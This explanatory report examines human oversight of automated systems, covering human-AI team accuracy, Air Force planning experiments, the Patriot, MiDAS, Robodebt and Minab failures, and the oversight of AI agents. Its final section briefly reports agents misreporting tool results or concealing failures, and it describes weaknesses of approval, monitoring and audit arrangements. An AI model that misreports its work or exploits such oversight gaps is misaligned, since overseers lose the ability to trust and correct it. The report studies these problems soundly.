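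None of these experiments tested whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse systems, which would require comparing what agencies buy and deploy with and without such rules. Support for this part of Green's argument comes mainly from the incentives that laws create. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave organisations a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what that person did. The UK's test of meaningful human involvement creates a similar incentive.

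Based on their findings, De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that designers should make it easier for people to identify and correct errors, because any statistical model will make mistakes and any software can develop a fault. They note that some people respond to the poor record of human reviewers by calling for full automation instead. In Allegheny County, that would have meant acting on every wrong score, including those that were too low for children who needed help.

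Green does not advocate full automation either. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public approves the system. Both positions allow human review that has been shown to catch errors, and they differ mainly over what a government may assume before it has that evidence.

Allegheny County could supply such evidence only because it discovered the fault, disclosed it and let researchers compare the wrong scores with the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such technical faults are common, but that organisations rarely choose to disclose them. An agency that records only its officials' final decisions cannot tell whether they corrected the software's mistakes or agreed with them.

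## Does a person with a machine decide better than either alone?

An agency may know how often its officials correct the software and still not know whether the software would do better without them. A team has what researchers call complementarity when it does better than either the person or the machine alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this as the team having a lower error than either one alone on the same cases. An easier test, called augmentation, compares people who have the software with people who don't. A team passes if the software helps the person, even if the person makes the software's results worse.

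### A hundred cases

Suppose an official and a piece of software judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The official is right in 80 and the software in 90. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 72 | 8 |
| Official wrong | 18 | 2 |

The official and the software agree in 74 of the 100 cases, including two in which both are wrong and nothing prompts the official to look again. They disagree in the other 26, which the official has to settle. An official who always deferred to the software would settle 18 of these correctly, and the team would score 90, the same as the software alone. To beat the software, the official must settle at least 19 correctly. Tossing a coin would settle about 13 correctly, giving a team score of about 85.

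The same result can be written as:

team score = 90 + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

An override would help in only 8 cases and do harm in 18. To improve on the software alone, the official therefore has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. An official who corrected 6 of the 8 errors would cancel the gain by wrongly overriding 6 of the 18 correct decisions.

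The assumption of independent errors also matters. If the official was wrong in every case the software got wrong, the software would be right in all ten disagreements and no override could help. If they were never wrong together, they would disagree in 30 cases, and choosing correctly every time would give a score of 100. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical study of the limits on team performance, includes a term for the correlation between the two members' errors. It cites Hemmer and colleagues, who trace complementarity to differences in what the two members know and can do. The Allegheny screeners had an advantage of this kind because they could hear the caller.

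### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of the older evidence. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 found in a search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review gives its results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. This puts results from different tasks on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

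On average, the combinations did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, the combinations again did worse than the better member alone (−0.27). When the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they did better on average (0.19), but that average came from only 34 of the 370 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most government work covered by oversight rules, such as approving a claim or engaging a target, is a choice between options.

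Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Where the person was better, the combination beat both (0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

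Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This matters because the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed. In the example of the 100 cases, an official who is better than the software can match the better score by keeping to their own view, and can beat it by deferring to the software in a few well-chosen cases. A weaker official who keeps to their own view makes the team do worse than the software alone.

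*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments behind these results predate the most advanced language models and mostly tested classifiers, which sort cases into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But agencies still use classifiers to score claims and tax returns, so the older findings remain relevant to that work.

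### Newer models

In October 2026 the same researchers published a second review, limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this gap to −0.20.

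The second comparison rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others never measured the AI alone. Those others could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did better than AI alone. The smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits from AI, so 0.53 may be too high.

AI agents did almost all the work of the review, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. A separate AI model matched 83 percent of the decisions on which papers to include. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than an agency could buy when the review came out. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, the earlier results suggest that adding a person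 would lower performance more often.

A team of a person and a language model can still outperform both members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with advice from a language model, which had received the output of a conventional optimisation method. These teams scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, the person using the optimisation method or the language model using it. This is an average over participants and three stock problems, so not every participant necessarily improved on the model.

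*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with AI advisers that were each correct 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The better it distinguished them, the more often participants beat both their own unaided score and the adviser's. The 2024 review found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Both findings can be true, because a confidence figure is useful only if it is lower when the machine is wrong.

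Teams can also avoid having to settle disagreements by dividing the cases in advance. Suppose 60 of the 100 cases are routine and 40 are unusual. The software is right in 59 of the routine cases and 31 of the unusual ones, while the official is right in 44 and 36. Their totals are still 90 and 80. If the software decides the routine cases and the official decides the unusual ones, together they get 95 right, and the official never has to guess when to trust the software. But the agency has to recognise an unusual case before anyone decides it.

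In the 2026 review, experiments that divided the work between person and machine had better results, whether the team was compared with the person alone or with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to settle whether dividing the work helps.

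### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force ran three DASH experiments in 2025, each on a different part of battle management. Companies and a military software team built tools in a week or two, and serving personnel used them in simulated battles. Five software teams worked with American and Canadian battle managers in the first experiment (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*), and seven software teams took part in each of the other two. The table gives the main published claims.

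| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted against a target or other object | Crews with tools decided seven times faster | Tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Software took about 8 seconds to produce 10 plans, and people took 16 minutes to produce 3 | Accuracy similar to people's |
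| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate a full course of action | Software took under a minute, and people took about 19 | 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of people's |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software in DASH 2 produced 400 times as many plans per second as humans did. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to check the software's plans.

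The software's plans needed checking. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiments, said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He gave the example of matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported, however, that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

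A battle manager who knew about the cloud would have had information the software lacked, which is the kind that makes a team better than the software alone. But Claude expected developers to build such factors into the software, which would remove the advantage.

### What the public results leave out

The gap between 97 and 48 percent in DASH 3 is hard to interpret because little is public about how the plans were judged. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force judged them itself, but the public accounts do not identify the judges, give their criteria or show whether they knew which plans came from software. The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 percent is the figure for the people as a group. A fair comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. One of the people was an enlisted airman with two years' training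 who had not worked with electronic warfare.

The number of trials is missing too. If people produced 25 plans and 12 were viable, the rate would be 48 percent, with a margin of error from about 30 to 67 percent. If 120 of 250 plans were viable, the rate would be the same, but the margin would narrow to about 42 to 54 percent. The reported speeds are also approximate. The official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, calls the software "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to under one cuts the time by about 95 percent or more.

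The largest omission is a comparison between the joint team and the software alone. DASH 1 and DASH 2 tested augmentation by comparing crews with and without tools. In DASH 1 the battle managers worked without tools first and then faced similar scenarios with them, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The published results of DASH 3 compare people against software. None of the three experiments provides viability scores for people, software and joint teams on the same problems, so the public evidence cannot establish complementarity.

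The Air Force may have the data, since its research laboratory collected information on performance, workload and teaming during DASH 2. Later experiments have added little public evidence. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a follow-up in May 2026 that linked all three tasks. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings with the tool in the time one had taken before, but the article does not report what share of the plans were viable. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The next experiment, which Henley described in September, again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but the published account gives no accuracy figures.

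### When the machine is better overall

If 97 percent of a tool's plans really are viable, a person reviewing 100 of them can catch at most three bad ones and could wrongly reject any of the other 97. Claude gave two reasons for keeping a person involved. The first, checking that plans are viable, weakens as the software improves. The second is that someone has to decide "this is the right thing to do". A viability score does not measure that, because a viable plan can still be unlawful or unwise.

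The same applies to civilian agencies. Where software is more accurate overall and officials cannot reliably tell when it is wrong, average accuracy is a reason to remove them. A government that wants to keep them needs a different reason, such as legitimacy, accountability or the handling of rare cases, and evidence for one of these does not support the others.

The argument from rare cases is that some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose officials review 10,000 automated benefit reductions. They introduce 100 errors that cost claimants £50 each, but prevent one that would have led to an eviction costing £20,000. The review makes the decisions less accurate but prevents a net £15,000 of harm. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about bail decisions and radiology, and recommend measures that weight errors by the harm they do.

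The argument works only if officials catch the rare error. One mistake in 10,000 barely changes an accuracy figure, so an agency would have to test its officials on such cases directly, and it should not assume they will do well. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues that used cases unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, teams of people and AI did no better than the AI alone. Research on automation bias has also found that reliable software gives officials little practice at spotting errors.

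Legitimacy is a different kind of reason to have a person decide, since people may be entitled to a human decision even if software would make fewer mistakes. The relevant evidence is what the law guarantees, whether those affected think the process is fair, and whether the official really considers each case. Accuracy still matters. In the 100 cases, the official alone would make ten more wrong decisions than the software alone. A legislature could reasonably accept those extra errors, but it should know how many there are when it does.

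To hold someone accountable for a decision, an agency needs evidence that the person could have understood and changed it. That person does not have to review every case. A senior manager who chose the software, set its limits and monitored its results could answer for 100 decisions without making any of them.

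## What happened when oversight failed, and who was held responsible?

In four well-documented failures, the people around an automated system could not or did not correct it. US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, Australia pursued welfare debts that people did not owe, and a US strike destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Michigan and Australia eventually paid compensation. Few individuals have faced any penalty in the four cases, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab.

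### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire automatically or on an operator's command. On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

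The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The software's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad, because they had to cover the many models in use worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture available at headquarters. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course if the crew had waited.

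The crew could have held their fire, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. They lacked epistemic access, because almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real missile might have killed them.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the first accident, crews kept their launchers on standby so they could not fire automatically. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, the crew received an order to make the launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate command. The crew had moved from in the loop to on the loop by changing one setting, apparently without realising it.

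The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and criticised its identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and the heavy reliance on automation. Patriot's designers had prepared it for large missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot units, which potentially gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even at a rate of one fatal mistake per million sightings, two million sightings would lead to two shootdowns. The board wanted operators to have more control.

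Neither the British summary nor the board's report blamed an individual, and the US military is not known to have punished anyone for the three deaths.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who had worked for half the quarter and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked while claiming them.

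The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer in time, the software could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing it. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

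The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from about two years of operation, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Roughly 44,000 of the findings were wrong: 85 percent of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which a person had some involvement.

The lower error rate does not prove that staff corrected the software. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the cases they handled may already have differed from the rest. "Some involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a brief look at the screen. Even if staff prevented many errors, almost half of the findings they were involved in were false, which is far too many for an accusation of fraud.

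No one at the agency oversaw the fully automated cases. Only the claimant could have stopped a mistake, and many claimants did not know there was a case against them. The agency had also laid off about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, which left fewer people to answer the phone when claimants discovered the debt. Some claimants went bankrupt.

In a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review the cases and not to make fraud findings by software alone. The state replaced the agency's director that year and refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state settled for $20 million a few months later. Claimants also sued individual officials and the companies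 that had supplied the software, but the public paid for most of the redress.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was a scheme Australia used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply further evidence, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

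Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they were out of work. Although the average is calculated correctly, using it this way would give a false result for almost anyone whose income varied.

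Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated far fewer discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme passed that work to benefit recipients, some of whom had to find records several years old. Staff could see that the method produced false debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in early 2017, but the scheme continued.

A Royal Commission, an independent inquiry with the power to compel evidence, published its report in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, but the proposal went to Cabinet without a proper account of that advice. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had failed to ensure that Cabinet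 was properly informed, a finding he rejected.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the frontline staff had epistemic access but little causal power. Senior officials had the power to stop the scheme and, at least in some cases, access to the advice that it was unlawful. Better information or an override button would not have helped the senior officials, because they lacked the intention to act on what they knew.

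The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts, and Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths.

The government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the commission revealed how much officials knew. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. It could impose penalties such as fines and reprimands only on those still working for the government. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred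 to it, then reversed its decision in 2025.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces were responsible. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

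A preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault, a US official told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026). But the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested Iran was to blame. Almost everything else known about the American investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

Sources disagree on the death toll. Those officials put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while the Iranian Red Crescent gave 175. Press accounts also differ on what Iranian state media reported. Gulf News gives 168 deaths, most of them children, whereas Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 children and 14 adults.

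#### What people could have seen

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that it had been walled off by 2017. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show bright murals and a soccer pitch. TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026) reports that Reuters found a local business listing and a school website with photographs of girls in class and at play.

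One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and why the school stayed on the target list for years.

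Officials may also have had a more general warning. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting databases carried alerts that much of the information on Iranian targets was years out of date. Three sources said senior commanders had approved strikes anyway, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so many fixed sites remained unchecked.

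The UN mission gave a different account of the intelligence, reporting that the United States had not properly verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site before relying on it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, since planners might have had an old record of the building and a newer report about who was inside. But they imply different failures, and there is not enough public evidence to determine which mattered more.

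#### What is known about Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources to help staff choose targets and plan operations. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its outdated classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Planning work that used to take hours took several minutes.

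The officials said some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying problems with it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the company has since added a feature to look for such problems.

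In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings. The later reports are compatible with this. The outdated record existed before anyone entered it into Maven, so the software did not create the original mistake. But staff may have checked the record less carefully because they thought Maven had already checked it, which would have made the mistake harder to catch. No public evidence establishes that Maven misidentified the school or chose it over other targets.

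Other checks had weakened. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. The Trump administration had also demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left staff less time to finalise the target list.

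If the leaks are accurate, which condition was missing depended on a person's place in the process. The staff who trusted Maven lacked epistemic access because they had an old record and mistakenly believed it had been checked. Commanders who dismissed the alerts knew that some of their information was unreliable and had the power to delay a strike, so their failure would be closer to that of the senior officials in Robodebt.

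#### Who has answered for it

The UN mission concluded that the strike was a war crime because the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Its findings are not legally binding, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility. Public accounts of the findings concern the United States as a state and do not name the people who approved the target.

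A US general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's investigation and submitted a report to the command in April. Cohen reports that by early July the Defense Intelligence Agency had still not received an order to carry out the detailed review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the investigation replaced that review. Another source said both could have taken place.

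In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. No one is publicly known to have faced discipline or charges over the strike.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. In her account, this protects the reputations of the technology and the organisations that built and bought it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

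One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. Public accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

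The Patriot crews seem to be in the position Elish describes. They were closest to the event, they had seconds or minutes to act, and the system controlled what they knew. But the inquiries traced the deaths to broad classification rules, missing equipment, training and excessive automation, and did not make the crews bear the blame. The Robodebt commission similarly focused on ministers and senior officials, and treated staff such as Taylor as people who had tried to stop the scheme.

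In Michigan's fully automated cases there was no operator to blame, so the blame fell on claimants, whom the state accused of fraud because of its own software's mistakes. Robodebt did much the same by requiring people to disprove debts. Elish's theory is about operators, but these cases suggest a broader version in which the consequences of an error fall on whoever has the least power to dispute it. In both schemes, this continued until courts or an inquiry intervened.

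It is too early to know whether Minab will become a case of the moral crumple zone. It would look like one if a final report blamed a few staff for trusting Maven, especially if the report left out who set the pace, dismissed the alerts and cut the civilian-harm team. But an operator with little control can still do wrong. Someone who could have looked at a recent image of the school and chose not to would bear some of the blame, however many others shared it.

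### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and influence it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually can, but a machine that learns from experience can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither of them may be able to predict what it will do.

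Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon doing something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and considered who might be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns. The commander ordered its use but did not choose its targets. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths like these, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

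None of the four cases is a responsibility gap of this kind, because none depended on a machine that had learned to behave unpredictably. Patriot followed fixed rules that its designers knew were broad. MiDAS and Robodebt spread income evenly over time, and anyone who tried the calculation on a seasonal worker could have predicted the result. In the Minab strike, the reported error was an old database entry. Maven includes machine learning, but no public account attributes the strike to an output nobody could have foreseen.

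These cases are closer to "the problem of many hands", the political scientist Dennis Thompson's 1980 phrase for decisions to which so many officials contribute that it is hard to say who is responsible. In the Tornado's case, one group wrote the classification rules, another trained the crew, and a third sent the battery into service before its communications equipment had arrived. Each contribution might look minor on its own. Investigators can still work out who did what if they have the evidence, whereas in Matthias's cases more evidence would not help.

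Testing his argument would require a system that had passed reasonable trials and then failed in a way its designers, buyers and users could not have anticipated. AI agents that plan their own actions may eventually provide such a case. But an agency that had not tested its software properly could easily claim that its failure was unforeseeable too. Michigan could not have excused itself by saying that nobody had predicted the error rate, because it could have checked a few hundred findings before it started taking people's wages.

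### Are those in charge still answerable?

The main reply to Sparrow is that someone chose to use the machine. A commander who releases a weapon that might attack the wrong people has chosen to expose them to that risk. The same is true of an agency that buys software or a minister who approves a scheme. They may not be able to predict a particular error, but they can ask how often errors happen, who will catch them, and whether the harm would be acceptable.

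Sparrow anticipated this reply. Armies already hold commanders responsible for weapons that sometimes miss, such as long-range artillery. He thought holding them responsible would become unfair as weapons made more of their own choices, since the commander's orders would no longer determine what the weapons did. This objection has some force against blaming commanders for every death as though they had chosen the victim, but much less against blaming them for using the weapon without adequate safeguards, which was their own choice.

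The law already has several ways to hold people and institutions to account, each with different requirements. Under the laws of war, commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Prosecutors must generally prove that a subordinate committed a crime, which is difficult if everyone involved made an honest mistake. A state can owe reparations for its forces' unlawful acts even if no one proves an individual's guilt. Courts can also order a government to compensate people, as Michigan's Supreme Court allowed, without deciding which official was most to blame.

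In Michigan and Australia, responsibility fell mostly on governments rather than individual officials. Victims received money, which a conviction alone would not have given them, but taxpayers provided it. An official who approves an unlawful scheme may have little to fear from a settlement reached years after they have changed jobs. Even in Australia, where investigators identified individual officials, several had left the public service, which could no longer penalise them.

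Blaming people at the top can also go too far. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the Minab site, so it is unclear whether Hegseth's staffing cuts caused the strike. He could be responsible for removing a safeguard even if it would have failed this time, but that is a different charge from causing the deaths. Palantir's contracts reportedly make the government responsible for the quality of the data. That may protect the company from legal liability, but a supplier that knew its users misunderstood the software would still have a reason to correct them.

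To separate these charges, investigators need to know what each person saw, what they could have done and when. The Robodebt commission could compel ministers and officials to give evidence, and it published its findings. Central Command holds the report on its own Minab strike. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

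## Can people oversee AI agents and general-purpose models?

Patriot, MiDAS and Robodebt each produced one kind of output, such as a missile symbol or a debt notice, which someone with the right evidence could have checked. An AI agent can take hundreds of actions towards a goal and choose most of them itself. Agents usually run on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. People direct these models with written instructions and can use them for almost any task that involves text.

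Suppose a benefits department tells an agent to resolve claims that have two addresses on file. For one claim, the agent picks the more recent address, sends a letter asking the claimant to confirm it, waits 28 days, records that nobody replied and proposes stopping the payment. An official seeing any one of these steps alone would probably approve it. But if the newer address was a typing error, the letter went to a stranger, and the department is about to stop paying someone who did nothing wrong.

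The official might see only a one-line summary: the claimant did not answer a verification letter within 28 days. This is true but omits the other address. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the material behind such a summary as long, dense and spread across several components. It includes the model's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and its exchanges with other agents. The paper also cites evidence that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or write reports that conceal a failure.

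Checking every step of an AI agent's work would take too long. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day, and an official who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need 24 hours.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

An agency can require approval for every action, require it only for actions on a list of risky ones, monitor the agent live, or audit its records later. The table applies these options to the address example.

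| Arrangement | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A letter with no address on it | A wrong address that looks normal |
| Approval of listed actions | An unjustified proposal to stop a payment | The choice of address, if nobody listed it as risky |
| Live monitoring | A sudden rise in stopped payments | One wrongful stop among many correct ones |
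| Later audit | A link between unanswered letters and recently changed addresses | Harm that claimants suffer before the audit |

Users who must approve every action can also develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93 percent of requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the approval rate does not measure how many of them users read. In another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving actions to monitoring them. The figures all come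 from one company's product, and caseworkers may behave differently from programmers.

Officials have less to review if they only have to approve actions on a list of risky ones. If one action in 100 needs approval, the official in the earlier calculation has about 29 to consider each day and can spend ten minutes on each. But someone has to predict which actions will be risky, and choosing an address, for example, may be harmless on most claims but disastrous on one.

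Live monitoring can reveal problems that nobody predicted. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff widely use an early version of its Mythos model as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring that use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute argues that agencies and companies should rely less on testing before release and more on gradual deployment, live data and repeated authorisation.

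An audit after the fact can cover far more activity than a person could watch. After four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected its models to the open internet during security tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access. It then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The audit found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the method works, but the audit cannot rule out incidents of a kind that both the scan and Claude would miss.

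### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, at least with current designs. Their argument has four main premises:

1. People must oversee agents while they work, because agents can take costly or irreversible actions, tests cannot cover every possible sequence, and reviewing the finished output misses some errors.
2. This oversight requires sustained attention, skill in the underlying task and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing.
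3. Extended use of AI weakens these abilities.
4. The companies that build agents and the organisations that use them do little to protect these abilities, because they judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and output.

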